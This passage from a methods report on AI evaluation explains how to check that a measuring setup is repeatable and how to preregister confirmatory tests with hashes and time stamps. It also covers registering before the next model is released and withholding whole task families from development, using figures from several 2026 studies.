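Capabilities that work like rules, such as adding correctly or never revealing a password, are different because testing can easily miss rare failures. A system that takes 40-bit inputs has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. If it fails on one unbroken block of a million, an evaluator who does not know where the block is and tries 10,000 inputs has less than a 1% chance of hitting it, so the results will almost certainly look the same as those of a perfect system. Wu and colleagues prove that telling zero failures from a given number of failures can take a number of tests that grows exponentially with the length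 of the input, even if the evaluator knows that the system is a fairly small logical circuit and chooses each test based on the previous answers.

The two results are compatible. A million failures in 1.1 trillion is a rate of about one in a million, so it is true that the system fails on fewer than 1% of randomly chosen inputs. The 300 clean trials are good evidence for that claim but poor evidence that the system never fails, especially if somebody can search for the block on purpose. If the evaluator knew from the system's structure that any faulty version would be wrong on half of all inputs, as with one simple class of functions in the paper, a few random tests would expose a faulty version. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model. The theory also assumes that the evaluator knows exactly which distribution of tasks the claim covers, which in practice is often the least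 certain part of the claim.

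## Checking that the measuring setup gives the same answer twice

An equivalence test compares scores from before and after a change, and it assumes that nothing else changed. If the same prompts, sent to the same model, score 70% on Monday and 66% on Thursday, a 4-point drop after rewording the prompts is not evidence that the wording mattered. The measuring setup includes everything between the task and the score: the service that hosts the model, the software that runs it, the prompt, and the scorer, which may itself be a language model.

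The evaluator should check the setup before the confirmatory test, using only development tasks, which are open to free inspection. Running the check on the private holdout would reveal its scores early, and the evaluator would then be making any adjustments after seeing results.

### How to run the check

1. Fix the model version, prompt, settings and scorer.
2. Run a small pilot to see how much the scores vary when nothing changes.
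3. Set a pass mark that is tight enough for the planned margin, and use the pilot to calculate how often a sound setup would meet it.
4. Repeat identical runs several times on one day and again on later days.
5. Separate the variation between runs from the variation between tasks.
6. If the setup misses the mark, stop and leave the holdout unused.

Step 5 matters because two very different systems can get the same score. A system may score 70% because it always fails the same 30% of tasks, or because it has a 70% chance of passing each task. If both were run again, the first system would get the same result on every task, while the other would change its outcome on 42% of tasks on average. A single run cannot distinguish them, so Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) treats repeated runs as a basic requirement. The research behind the comment used five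 runs per task.

If the evaluator runs n tasks k times each, the variance of the average score is (T + R/k)/n. T is the variance of the system's chance of success across tasks. R is the variance between runs of the same task, which equals half the share of tasks that change outcome between two identical runs. Running each task more times reduces only the R/k term.

In the previous section's example, 15% of tasks changed outcome and a 5-point margin required 514 tasks. If 10% change outcome even when the evaluator changes nothing, averaging five runs on each side cuts the variance from 0.15 to 0.05 + 0.10/5 = 0.07, and the number of tasks required falls to 240. The total number of runs rises from 1,028 to 2,400, so averaging is worth doing when tasks are scarcer than computing time.

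The same figures can be used to set the pass mark. On 200 development tasks, a single run's score would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Suppose the setup passes if an equivalence test shows that the averages on two days differ by less than 2.5 points, half the planned margin. A setup that has not drifted passes only 61% of the time with five runs a day, but 94% of the time with ten. With ten runs, a setup that has shifted by 2.5 points still passes at most 5% of the time. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, recommend committing to a pass mark only if a sound setup would meet it at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%.

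If the check fails, the evaluator can repair the setup and run the check again, but should report every attempt. If the check is repeated until it passes, the pass may be due only to chance.

### Two campaigns that stopped at the check

Zhu and Zhang did not run a pilot, and they learned from their results how useful one would have been. They wanted to know whether a language model can tell, from the first steps of another model's solution, whether the answer will be right. They preregistered two campaigns. In each, the model acting as judge had to meet certain pass marks before they would test anything else. The judge failed both times, so their original question is still open.

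In the first campaign, GPT-4o mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, saw a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a solution's steps and estimated the chance that its answer was right. It ran on a shared commercial service with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. When Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session, the median change in the estimates was 0.007, within the 0.03 they had allowed. The order of the four solutions was much less stable. The median rank correlation between the two readings was 0.400, below the required 0.90, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

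These two results are compatible because there was almost nothing to rank. In about 84% of problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong. In a typical group, the two closest estimates differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, millions of times less than the noise. The pass mark was also stricter than it looks, because swapping two neighbours among four untied solutions lowers the correlation to 0.8. More sampling would not have helped, since in a simulation with up to 500 samples per estimate, or 748,000 calls, none of the 500 repeats reached 0.90.

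In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions at once. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, waited at least 24 hours and sent the same bytes again. The ranking was unchanged for 78 requests, short of the required 99. Nothing else they recorded about the responses, including the model name, differed between the two days.

Half of the 22 altered rankings differed by one swap between neighbours. The judge put the same solution first in 95 of the 100 replays, and 98.6% of pairwise orderings agreed. If the plan had let the evaluator pick the measure afterwards, they could have called the judge almost perfectly stable. But if an evaluation uses only the top choice, the plan should base its pass mark on how often that choice stays the same, which was 95% here, rather than on the strictest measure.

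Zhu and Zhang logged 52,988 request attempts across the two campaigns. That total is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because the two verdicts are based on 31 groups of solutions and 100 replays.

#### What the follow-up tests showed

Zhu and Zhang initially called the second failure "overnight drift". They then sent the same 100 requests five times on each of two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so waiting overnight added no measurable disagreement. Over five more days, the medians were 81.5% for the same day and 81.0% for different days, although agreement within the least consistent day was only 78.0%.

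The same test on models from four providers (Mistral, Qwen, OpenAI and DeepSeek) gave same-day medians between 74% and 88%. Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on a server with software meant to give the same result no matter how many requests it processes together. Agreement, excluding malformed replies, was 98.7% on a quiet server and 89.3% when eight other streams of requests were running. Heavy load is therefore enough to cause instability of this size, but Zhu and Zhang could not show that it caused the instability on the commercial services.

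They can conclude only that clean logs and identical requests are not enough to make a measurement repeatable. They do not conclude that model judges are unusable or that any provider's service is poor. The evidence on near-ties comes from one judge and one kind of arithmetic problem, and their own task design produced those ties. They also set both pass marks before anyone had measured the noise, and a pilot of about 2% of the calls would have shown that neither mark was achievable. Combining several rankings per request might make the method workable. In their simulation, exact agreement rose to 98% with five rankings and 99.9% with nine.

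A benchmark average is less exposed than a ranking, because tasks that flip in opposite directions largely cancel.

### When only the scoring rule moves

Repeating a run with the same scoring rule cannot show whether another defensible rule would give a different answer. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) tested for this by keeping the systems' outputs fixed and changing only the scoring. Their main test case was software that reads a document and lists the relationships between the people, places and organisations in it. They measured how much better each system did when the two related names appeared in the same sentence than when they appeared in different sentences.

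Under the original answer key, this gap was clearly larger for one system than for its rival, by 3.1 points. Under a corrected key, with the same outputs, the gap was 0.5 points smaller for that system than for its rival, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Across 57 such checks, the order of two systems reversed 13 times. Ten of those reversals came from the choice between a fixed cutoff for accepting a relationship and the cutoff each system had learned, so they are closer to one finding than to ten. The other three came from the answer key. Lu and colleagues class all 57 checks as exploratory. Their confirmatory results concern other comparisons, and much of the data for those existed before they registered the analysis. They also had to retrain the systems, because the released versions scored 3.6 to 10 points below the published results.

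Their tests on other tasks suggest that the rankings at risk are those between systems with similar scores. For 45 systems on TACRED, another benchmark of this kind, a corrected answer key reversed the order of 88 of 990 pairs. All 88 were statistical ties once they averaged over both keys. With three code-writing models, tougher tests lowered one model's pass rate from 79% to 66% but did not change which model ranked first. The paper also reports its failed predictions. One was that the sign of a result would agree in fewer than 80% of 15 random seeds, but it agreed in 13 of the 15.

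An evaluator can do the same check with little computation by saving every raw output and rescoring it under each rule that was a serious option. Lu and colleagues ran fourteen of these audits in 47 seconds on an ordinary processor. The plan still has to name one rule for the confirmatory test.

### Prompts, scaffolds and providers

A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, gives figures on the rest of the setup, though the post presents its writers' own views. They ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeat runs with nothing changed varied about as much. Without those repeats, someone could easily have attributed the 6-point spread to the prompts.

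The *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results, has a larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, give older examples. GPT-4o scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another, and Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom one. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model, which reached only 33% with Epoch's tools. (That last comparison mixes two organisations' runs, so the scaffold may not explain all of it.)

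Upgrades to the measuring setup can also change a single evaluator's results over time. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch replaced its scaffold, environment and token limits on 12 February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Any difference between a January score and a March score would have included the effect of the upgrade. Evaluators also differ in which tasks they count. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

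Open models add another source of variation, because many companies host the same one. Epoch AI tested GPT-OSS 120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA-Diamond, averaging four runs per provider. Scores differed by provider for every model. Some providers refused requests when traffic was high, cut responses short, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. In one case Amazon's service did not receive the setting for how long GPT-OSS should reason, so all three reasoning levels performed alike. Providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. The test counted failed requests as wrong answers, which Epoch does not normally do in its published results, so some of the gaps are larger than a careful evaluator would see.

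Despite these problems, some published scores are reproducible. In a separate comparison of models released between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores closely matched those from its independent runs. A short multiple-choice test like GPQA leaves less room for discrepancies than a long coding task with tools.

### What the evaluator can fix and what only the provider can

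| Cause of differing scores | What the evaluator can do | What only the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes behind its name | Request a dated version and log the name returned with each response | Keep that version available and announce changes in how it runs |
| Prompt, scaffold, token limit or scorer differs | Fix and log each one | Apply the settings it accepts |
| Identical requests get different responses | Repeat runs and average them | Offer processing that does not depend on load |
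| Requests fail or responses stop early | Decide in advance when to retry, and report the failures | State the true limits and repair faults |

Evaluators should test settings themselves rather than rely on documentation. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a provider's service did not behave as documented, including a response that ran to 39 times the token limit. One provider rejected a temperature of zero.

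Logging has limits too. Some services return a "fingerprint" code with each response to identify the system behind it. OpenAI's code took 19 different values during one day of testing, and responses that shared a code agreed no more often than responses that did not. DeepSeek's rankings agreed only 88% of the time, even though its code never changed. Evaluators can use a new fingerprint as a sign that something has changed, but they cannot assume that responses will repeat while the fingerprint stays the same.

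Evaluators who cannot control the service can alternate the two conditions, sending each task with prompt A and then prompt B within minutes, so that a slow change in the service affects both about equally. Hosting an open model gives the evaluator control over most of what is listed in the provider's column, but the result on the busy server shows that a self-hosted setup also needs checking under realistic load. With a closed model, the evaluator can vouch only for how the service behaved during the test.

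## Writing the plan and showing that it came before the results

Once the measuring setup has passed its check, the evaluator can write the plan for the confirmatory test. A good plan settles every choice that could change the verdict. The plan also has to come before the results, and outsiders need some reason to believe it did. In a medical trial, most of that reason comes from the months doctors need to recruit and treat patients. But anyone with access to a released AI model can run a whole test in an afternoon and write the plan afterward.

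### What the plan should settle

PREP-Eval, the protocol that Carro and colleagues propose, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase and add a final report at the end of the sixth, explaining any departures from the plan. They also record the purpose of the evaluation separately from its technical objectives. For a stability claim, the purpose might be to decide whether a company can switch to a shorter prompt, and the objective might be to show that the switch changes accuracy by no more than 5 points. Recording the purpose lets readers judge whether 5 points is a sensible margin.

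The order of PREP-Eval's phases needs two changes for a confirmatory test. The protocol schedules pilot runs after registration, but an evaluator who uses a pilot to choose the sample size needs to run it before registering. PREP-Eval also lets evaluators explore the data and adjust the analysis plan before they run the planned analysis. They have to document any adjustment, but it is safer to run the planned test first and explore afterwards. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with five existing studies and one hypothetical case. These examples show that evaluators can fill in the forms, but they don't show that doing so reduces selective reporting.

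The template in Vaccaro's paper goes into more detail about the system under test. It asks for:

- the exact model version ("gpt-4-0125-preview", not "GPT-4") and the date of access, or, for an open model, a code that identifies the exact file and the numerical precision;
- every prompt word for word, including standing instructions and worked examples;
- the sampling settings, and the limits on tokens, time and retries;
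- the outcome measure, the statistical test and the decision rule;
- the treatment of refusals, malformed answers and filtered responses;
- the version and prompt of any model that acts as a scorer.

These entries can decide the verdict, even though most of them seem like minor details. Suppose a model completes 70% of tasks with prompt A, and prompt B leaves its ability unchanged but makes it refuse 8% of tasks at random. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, accuracy falls to 64.4%, a drop of more than 5 points. If the evaluator excludes them, accuracy stays at 70%. Unequal budgets can also mislead, because a higher token limit under prompt B could hide a real loss.

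When models score the answers, the plan needs a rule for handling disagreements between them. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models could work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds from descriptions of everyday events. Two models judged every answer. Zhang registered a rule that if they disagreed on more than 25% of answers, a person would settle the disputed cases. Without such a rule, an evaluator could see the scores before deciding which judge to believe.

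A stopping rule matters just as much. If the evaluator repeats the equivalence test after each fifth of the tasks and stops at the first success, a family whose true change equals the margin has about a 13% chance of wrongly passing, compared with 5% for a single test. The simplest rule is to run every planned task before looking at any score.

Evaluators should also write down how they will interpret each possible outcome, including an inconclusive one. Filling in a form may not make the plan precise enough. When Jessica Hullman and colleagues watched doctoral students fill in a registration form, the researchers had to remind several students to be specific about metrics and data transformations. A colleague who tries to reach two different verdicts from one draft plan would probably find more gaps than the person who wrote it.

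### Pilots, staged plans and exploration

Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried in piloting, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the final hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is often good design, but the chosen prompt may be the one that produced the expected pattern.

What an evaluator tried before registering a plan affects how far a stability result extends. Suppose an evaluator tries fifteen rewordings on development tasks and registers the one whose score is closest to the original wording's. A confirmatory test on new tasks is still a fair test of that rewording, but it provides little evidence about rewording in general, because the other fourteen may have moved the score much more. Readers need to see all fifteen development scores to know whether the claim covers rewording in general or only the registered one.

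Sometimes the evaluator cannot set a number until the pilot is over. Vaccaro allows staged plans in such cases if the rule for the next stage is already written down. In her example, the researchers will add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%. Hullman and colleagues use two forms for predictive models. Researchers complete the first before training, describing the problem, data, metrics and baselines. They complete the second after validation but before they open the test data, adding the prediction method and training details.

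Some critics worry that registration would discourage discovery, since researchers often find interesting behaviour by accident. Vaccaro replies that they can still explore and report what they find, as long as they label it exploratory. This is a good answer for stability claims, because evaluators can explore the development tasks as much as they like. Some projects are hard to register, as one of Hullman's students realised about his earlier work on finding behaviours inside language models. Researchers doing such work do not need a plan, but they should not claim to have confirmed anything.

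### A model plan for six task families

The following plan is for an imaginary coding assistant. It uses the margin and sample size worked out earlier for a claim that must hold in all six families.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to replace prompt A with the shorter prompt B |
| Claim | The switch changes the share of tasks completed by at most 5 percentage points in each of the six families |
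| System | Model X, dated version; temperature 1; limit of 8,000 output tokens under both prompts; run stops if the service returns another model name |
| Prompts | A and B, word for word, in an appendix |
| Task families | Database queries, web servers, log parsing, file conversion, unit tests, access permissions |
| Sample | 840 tasks per family, none of them run before |
| Procedure | One run per task with each prompt, minutes apart, in random order |
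| Scorer | Each task's own test program, in a locked version |
| Exclusions | Refusals, malformed answers and truncated answers count as failures. After three server errors, the task drops out under both prompts. A family that loses more than 1% of its tasks is inconclusive |
| Test | Paired equivalence test in each family, at 5% on each side |
| Stopping rule | Run all 5,040 tasks under both prompts before viewing scores; add none afterwards |
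| All six families pass | Claim supported for this rewording and these families |
| Any family changes by clearly more than 5 points, after Holm's correction | Claim refuted; name the family |
| Anything else | Inconclusive; keep prompt A |
| Pilot history | Eight versions of prompt B tried on 200 development tasks, all scores attached; about 15% of tasks changed outcome |
| Exploratory analyses | Which tasks flipped in each direction, and why |

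The sample size assumes that 15% of tasks change outcome between the two prompts. If the true share is 20% in every family, the chance that all six families pass falls from 80% to about half, even when the prompts are equally good. A staged plan could avoid this drop by setting the number of tasks per family at 5,590 times the share found in the pilot, or about 1,120 tasks if that share is 20%.

This plan covers only one rewording at one temperature, and critics can fairly call that choice arbitrary. Vaccaro replies that researchers can register a whole set of prompts, models and settings, along with a rule for combining the results. But Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that stability across a hand-picked set does not limit how large the error could be outside that set. Both points are correct, so a full report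 on a registered set supports a claim about that set only.

The evaluator can extend the claim to untested specifications by sampling. In Vaccaro's study of 2,430 specifications, for example, a researcher could register the full list, draw 60 at random and test those. If all 60 passed, the researcher could say with 95% confidence that at least about 95% of the full list would pass the same test. This conclusion would not cover specifications outside the list.

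### Why a date is weak evidence

John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can search through many set-ups without anyone noticing. She compares such experiments to reviews of published studies, which researchers can also redo endlessly at almost no cost and now often register in advance.

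Her reply shows that some restraint is needed, but not that registration provides it. Because the tests are easy to run, an evaluator can also get the results before registering a plan. Someone could run the six-family test, see one family fail, write and register a plan for the other five, and run the test the next day as if for the first time. The time stamp would be accurate, and the plan would look exemplary. The comparison with reviews does not help much, because wide use of a practice is not evidence that it works.

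Vaccaro's template requires researchers to attest that data collection has not begun and to disclose their pilots. She accepts that dishonest people can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. That should help with the larger number of people who would fudge an unrecorded choice but not sign a false statement. One of Hullman's students saw the same weakness, and Hullman concedes that "it's still an honor system".

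Carro and colleagues suggest getting outside feedback on the plan. If reviewers ask for even minor changes, somebody who has already run the study can no longer present the old results as the planned ones. This deters cheating when repeating the study takes months. But with a language model, the evaluator can privately run the revised version before agreeing to it. Reviewers would have more control if they waited until the evaluator had filed the plan and then chose the random seed used to draw the tasks.

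### Time stamps, hashes and locked files

Public registries such as OSF Registries and AsPredicted record when they received a plan, so the evaluator cannot quietly alter it later. But some plans have to stay secret for a while, such as one that describes the private holdout and could reveal its tasks. Carro and colleagues therefore allow private registration, and a *cryptographic hash* lets the evaluator prove later what a secret plan contained.

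A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a code usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given code.

1. Write the plan, and add a long random string at the end.
2. Compute the hash and send it to an independent service, which signs it with the date.
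3. Run the test.
4. Publish the plan with its random string, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, a developer who suspected which six families were in the holdout could hash likely versions of the plan until a code matched.

A hash does not stop an evaluator from preparing several plans. There are 63 ways to choose one or more families from six, so an evaluator could timestamp a hash for each choice and later reveal only the plan that fits the results. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. Neither safeguard works for hashes alone, because nearly identical plans have unrelated hashes and readers cannot recover a plan from its hash. Evaluators should therefore log their hashes publicly under their own names, so that readers can count them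 and ask to see the other plans.

PRML, a tool whose developer is seeking funds on Manifund, combines most of these steps. It hashes a file of nine fields, gets a time stamp from an independent authority and can add the hash to a public log. The resulting receipt proves that the file existed before the time stamp. The developer claims only that it proves the pass mark came before the run, but it does not strictly prove this, because an evaluator could run the test first and still get a valid receipt. PRML cannot yet link the file to the run, which the developer calls the main remaining technical gap.

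The developer also read all 29 published case studies from a Singapore government-backed testing scheme, and reports that a reader could recover the decision rule in three of them. The developer has a product to promote, but has published the ledger behind this count. PRML has almost no users so far. One assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. A client who holds a dated copy of such a plan can serve as the independent witness, and in that case a hash adds little.

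Zhang locked each physics plan in a file that contained the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts, with the file's own hash in the header. Zhang stored the files in git, software that keeps successive versions, and set up an automatic check that recomputed the hash at every change. Editing one character made the check fail. If Zhang found a flaw after running an experiment, the rule was to create a new version and keep the old one.

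This works well against careless or gradual changes, such as softening a criterion after an awkward result. It is weaker against the person who runs the repository, who can switch off the check, set the dates on new entries and rewrite the history before anyone else has a copy. Zhang does not describe an outside time stamp. Sending the hash to an independent service would have fixed the date with almost no effort, though it would not have shown that the plan came before the results.

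Publishing the code is not enough, although many machine-learning researchers think it is because anyone can rerun an AI experiment cheaply. As Vaccaro points out, the code reproduces only the path the researcher chose to report. In the earlier example of twenty equally good configurations, rerunning the winner on the same tasks would only reproduce its inflated score. Open code is still valuable because it lets sceptics try other prompts and tasks, but few will do that work.

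### When the results already exist

Some evaluations use old data, so nobody can register a plan before the results exist. Singh's study of compressed models used evaluation records that were already public. He froze the protocol on 15 July 2026, after two feasibility probes had shown him part of the results. He named both probes in the protocol and kept their 99 comparisons in the collection, but excluded them from the headline figures, which came from the other 1,707. He also fixed the list of model pairs before computing any further statistics, dated each later amendment, and noted whether he had seen results when he made it.

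This disclosure lets a reader recalculate the results without the contaminated data, which a date alone would not. The reader must still trust Singh's statement that he had looked at nothing else. What he learned from the probes could also have shaped his rules for the remaining data, even with the 99 comparisons left out. Evaluators of released models have much the same problem whenever they have used a model before writing the plan, so every registration should list what they had already run and seen.

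### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register their analysis before the model they will test is available, so that nobody has to rely on anyone's word. The protocol is meant to counter *p-hacking*, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. It has four steps.

1. Settle the procedure on current models.
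2. Register the prompts, settings and analysis, with a rule for which future models qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying release.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

An outsider has to be able to tell from the rule whether any new release qualifies. Otherwise the researcher could skip an inconvenient release and wait for the next. The rule can specify model families and set a price limit, a minimum benchmark score or a maximum share of invalid answers.

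#### The two tasks

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues needed questions where they knew any positive finding would be false. In one task, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers took the true share of AI reviews to be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. No diet programme had started between the two days, and across the full dataset the later day was lower about half the time. A dishonest researcher might want the models to pick the later day more often, as evidence that such a programme had worked.

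They ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations. Some varied the prompt, for example by suggesting that polished writing is a sign of AI. Others added worked examples, raised the temperature or presented ten items at once. A *hack* was any combination of model and configuration that crossed a fixed threshold. The researchers then checked whether the same configuration also crossed that threshold on the next model released.

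| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Later day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Bar for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Usable combinations that crossed the bar | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Fourteen of the models were available before the researchers registered their own study on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying release after that was xAI's Grok 4.20, on 31 March. Seven configurations had produced hacks on the model just before it, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. This prospective test agrees with the retrospective results, but it is small. All seven outcomes come from one pair of models, and even if they were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 49% to 97%.

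#### How much the failures show

On the food diaries, 27% of hacks carried over to the next model, but the table shows that 24% of all combinations met the threshold. A configuration that had worked on the last model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on the next. Many of these hacks were probably luck, since a model guessing at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Testing the same model on new diaries would probably have exposed many of them too.

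In the peer reviews, however, 26% of hacks carried over, compared with 12% of all combinations that crossed the bar. Some configurations therefore pushed successive models the same way, and changing the model does not remove a bias that models share.

The threshold was also low, at 53%. With 100 pairs of diaries, a result would need to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 hacks did, both on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thomas and colleagues chose 53% so that they could detect small shifts, and they report that the protocol holds up under most other thresholds. Still, the experiment mostly concerns shifts of a few points rather than p-hacking in the usual sense.

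They also tested more determined opponents, researchers who registered either the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of hacks still failed. With models from only one provider, at least 50% failed, though the numbers were small.

To check that the safeguard did not also suppress true effects, the researchers resampled the diaries to create real differences of known size. They found that the next model detected these differences about as often as a repeat run on the same model. They infer this from overlapping confidence intervals, which do not show that the two rates are equal.

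Waiting for a new model and then running the study would not give the same protection as registering first, because the researcher could search for a configuration that works on that model. Four of the six models released after registration still had at least one such configuration. The wait is short, with a median of 10.3 days to the next release for someone registering on a random day during the study period.

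#### What it leaves unprotected

About a quarter of the hacks survived, and a persistent researcher could exploit that. If each independent attempt had a 27% chance of success, registering again for each of three successive releases would produce at least one false finding 61% of the time. That would take roughly a month at the recent pace of releases. The protocol therefore still needs a public record of every registration, including those that led to no finding.

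The protection also works only if the researcher cannot use the new model early. Grok 4.20 came out six days after the registration, so xAI almost certainly had a working version when the plan was registered. Outside academics had no access, but developers and evaluators who test models before release could have run the analysis before registering. They would have to register much earlier or disclose their access.

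The protocol also doesn't replace the tasks. The next model answers the same 100 items, so any lack of representativeness remains, and the items may have entered the model's training data in the meantime. Thomas and colleagues add that they tested only two yes-or-no tasks and that other kinds of output and analysis remain open questions.

For stability claims, the protocol's largest limit is that it tests a different model from the one in use. A company that wants to know whether a new prompt changes the behaviour of its current model cannot find out by testing next month's model. The protocol suits claims about a method, such as "this rewording makes little difference on current models", and claims about updates. For example, an evaluator could register that the next version of model X will stay within 5 points of the present one in each of six families, and nobody outside the developer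 could know the result in advance.

If a model is already on the market, the evaluator has to be kept from seeing the results in some other way. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* describes a method meant for regulators who want to know how well a developer understands its model. The regulator asks the developer to predict the results of new tests, and prevents cheating by putting the developer in a monitored setting where it cannot run those tests before answering. An evaluator's plan would be protected in the same way if someone else held the confirmatory tasks until the plan was on file.

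## Choosing which task families to withhold and keeping them private

The evaluator has to choose the confirmatory tasks before someone else can hold them. The usual method is to shuffle all the tasks and withhold half. This works badly when tasks come in families, because an evaluator who has studied half of a family already knows a good deal about the other half.

### How a shared template leaks

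Suppose an evaluator has ten families of 80 tasks and wants to replace a long prompt with a short one. Every task in a family follows one template. In the log-parsing family, each task is to count the failed requests on a given date in a server log, and only the dates and numbers vary. The long prompt includes a line explaining that the logs put the day before the month. The short prompt omits it, and accuracy on log parsing falls by 20 points. Two other families lose 20 points each because of other missing lines.

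The evaluator shuffles the 800 tasks, uses 400 for development and withholds the rest. The development scores show the three drops, so the evaluator puts the three missing lines back. The two prompts now do equally well on the withheld tasks in all ten families, and the switch passes as stable. That verdict is correct for these ten families, but a buyer may use the system on other kinds of task, where other missing lines matter. If three in every ten new families lose 20 points, average accuracy across the new families falls by 6 points, a drop that the withheld tasks did not show.

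Withholding five whole families would probably have exposed the problem. The evaluator could have repaired drops only in the five development families, and a random choice of five would withhold at least one of the three affected families 92% of the time.

Testing on unseen tasks from named families can support the claim in the model plan for the coding assistant, "stable in every listed family". A claim about new families of the same kind requires testing on whole families that played no part in development.

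Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, withheld both individual questions and whole benchmarks from development. The study used Ouro, a language model that runs its input through the same layers up to four times. Pagadala trained a small predictor to stop the model early when further passes were unlikely to change the answer, aiming to save computation while losing at most 1 point of accuracy. Of the 8,517 multiple-choice test questions, 4,750 came from three benchmarks that had also supplied development questions, and 3,767 came from two that had not. Accuracy fell by between 0.17 and 0.60 points on the three familiar benchmarks and by 3.26 points on Social IQa, one of the two new ones.

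Part of that gap may exist because Pagadala tuned the stopping rule separately for each familiar benchmark but had to use one general rule for the new ones. Still, anyone who applies the predictor to a new kind of question will also have to use a general rule. Ouro's built-in stopping rule stayed within the 1-point limit on Social IQa, so the limit was achievable there.

### Splitting by family

1. Record the source, the template and the environment of every task.
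2. Put tasks that share any of these into the same family.
3. Assign whole families at random to development or to the private holdout.
4. Check for overlap between the two sides.
5. Seal the list before running any system on the withheld tasks.

The source is the document, code repository or author behind a task. The template is the wording pattern or program that generates the task, and the environment is the software, files and tools the system works with. Links can form chains, so if task A shares a repository with task B, and B shares a template with task C, all three belong together.

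Taken literally, step 2 could merge all the families, since every task may run on the same version of Linux. A better test is whether a trick learned on one task would help with the other. In doubtful cases, the evaluator should merge the families. Merging too much leaves fewer independent families and makes the result less precise, but separating two families that belong together can defeat the purpose of the holdout.

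#### Why chance should make the split

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that did better than predicted on some tasks also did so on others. They ran 15 models on simulated customer-service tasks at a bank and compared each model's performance with what its scores on ordinary benchmarks would predict. They sorted the 93 tasks that all the models had attempted into 17 groups by scenario, then put seven whole groups (37 tasks) on one side and the other ten (56 tasks) on the other. When the models were ranked by how far they finished above or below their predictions overall, the rankings on the two sides were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Neither side was secret, so this was a test of stability across scenarios rather than a private holdout.

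There are 19,448 ways to divide 17 groups into seven and ten, and the choice can matter a great deal. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis on 20 more splits. The overall correlation stayed between 0.55 and 0.86, but the correlation for planning, one of the seven skills they scored, ranged from −0.36 to 0.78. Someone free to choose a split after seeing the scores could have reported that planning results carry over to new scenarios, or that they reverse. (The 20 splits reuse the same 93 tasks, so they show how sensitive the result is to the split and do not count as 20 replications.)

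An evaluator can use a hash function to make a draw that others can check. The evaluator joins a random string, called a *salt*, to each family's name, hashes each combination, sorts the families by hash and withholds those at the top of the list. Anyone with the salt can repeat the draw. But an evaluator could try many salts and keep the one that gives a convenient split, so another person should supply the salt once the list of families is final. Pagadala used a salted hash to separate 8,517 test questions from 20,250 development questions. To withhold whole families, the evaluator should hash family names, because hashing task names would scatter a family's tasks across both sides of the split.

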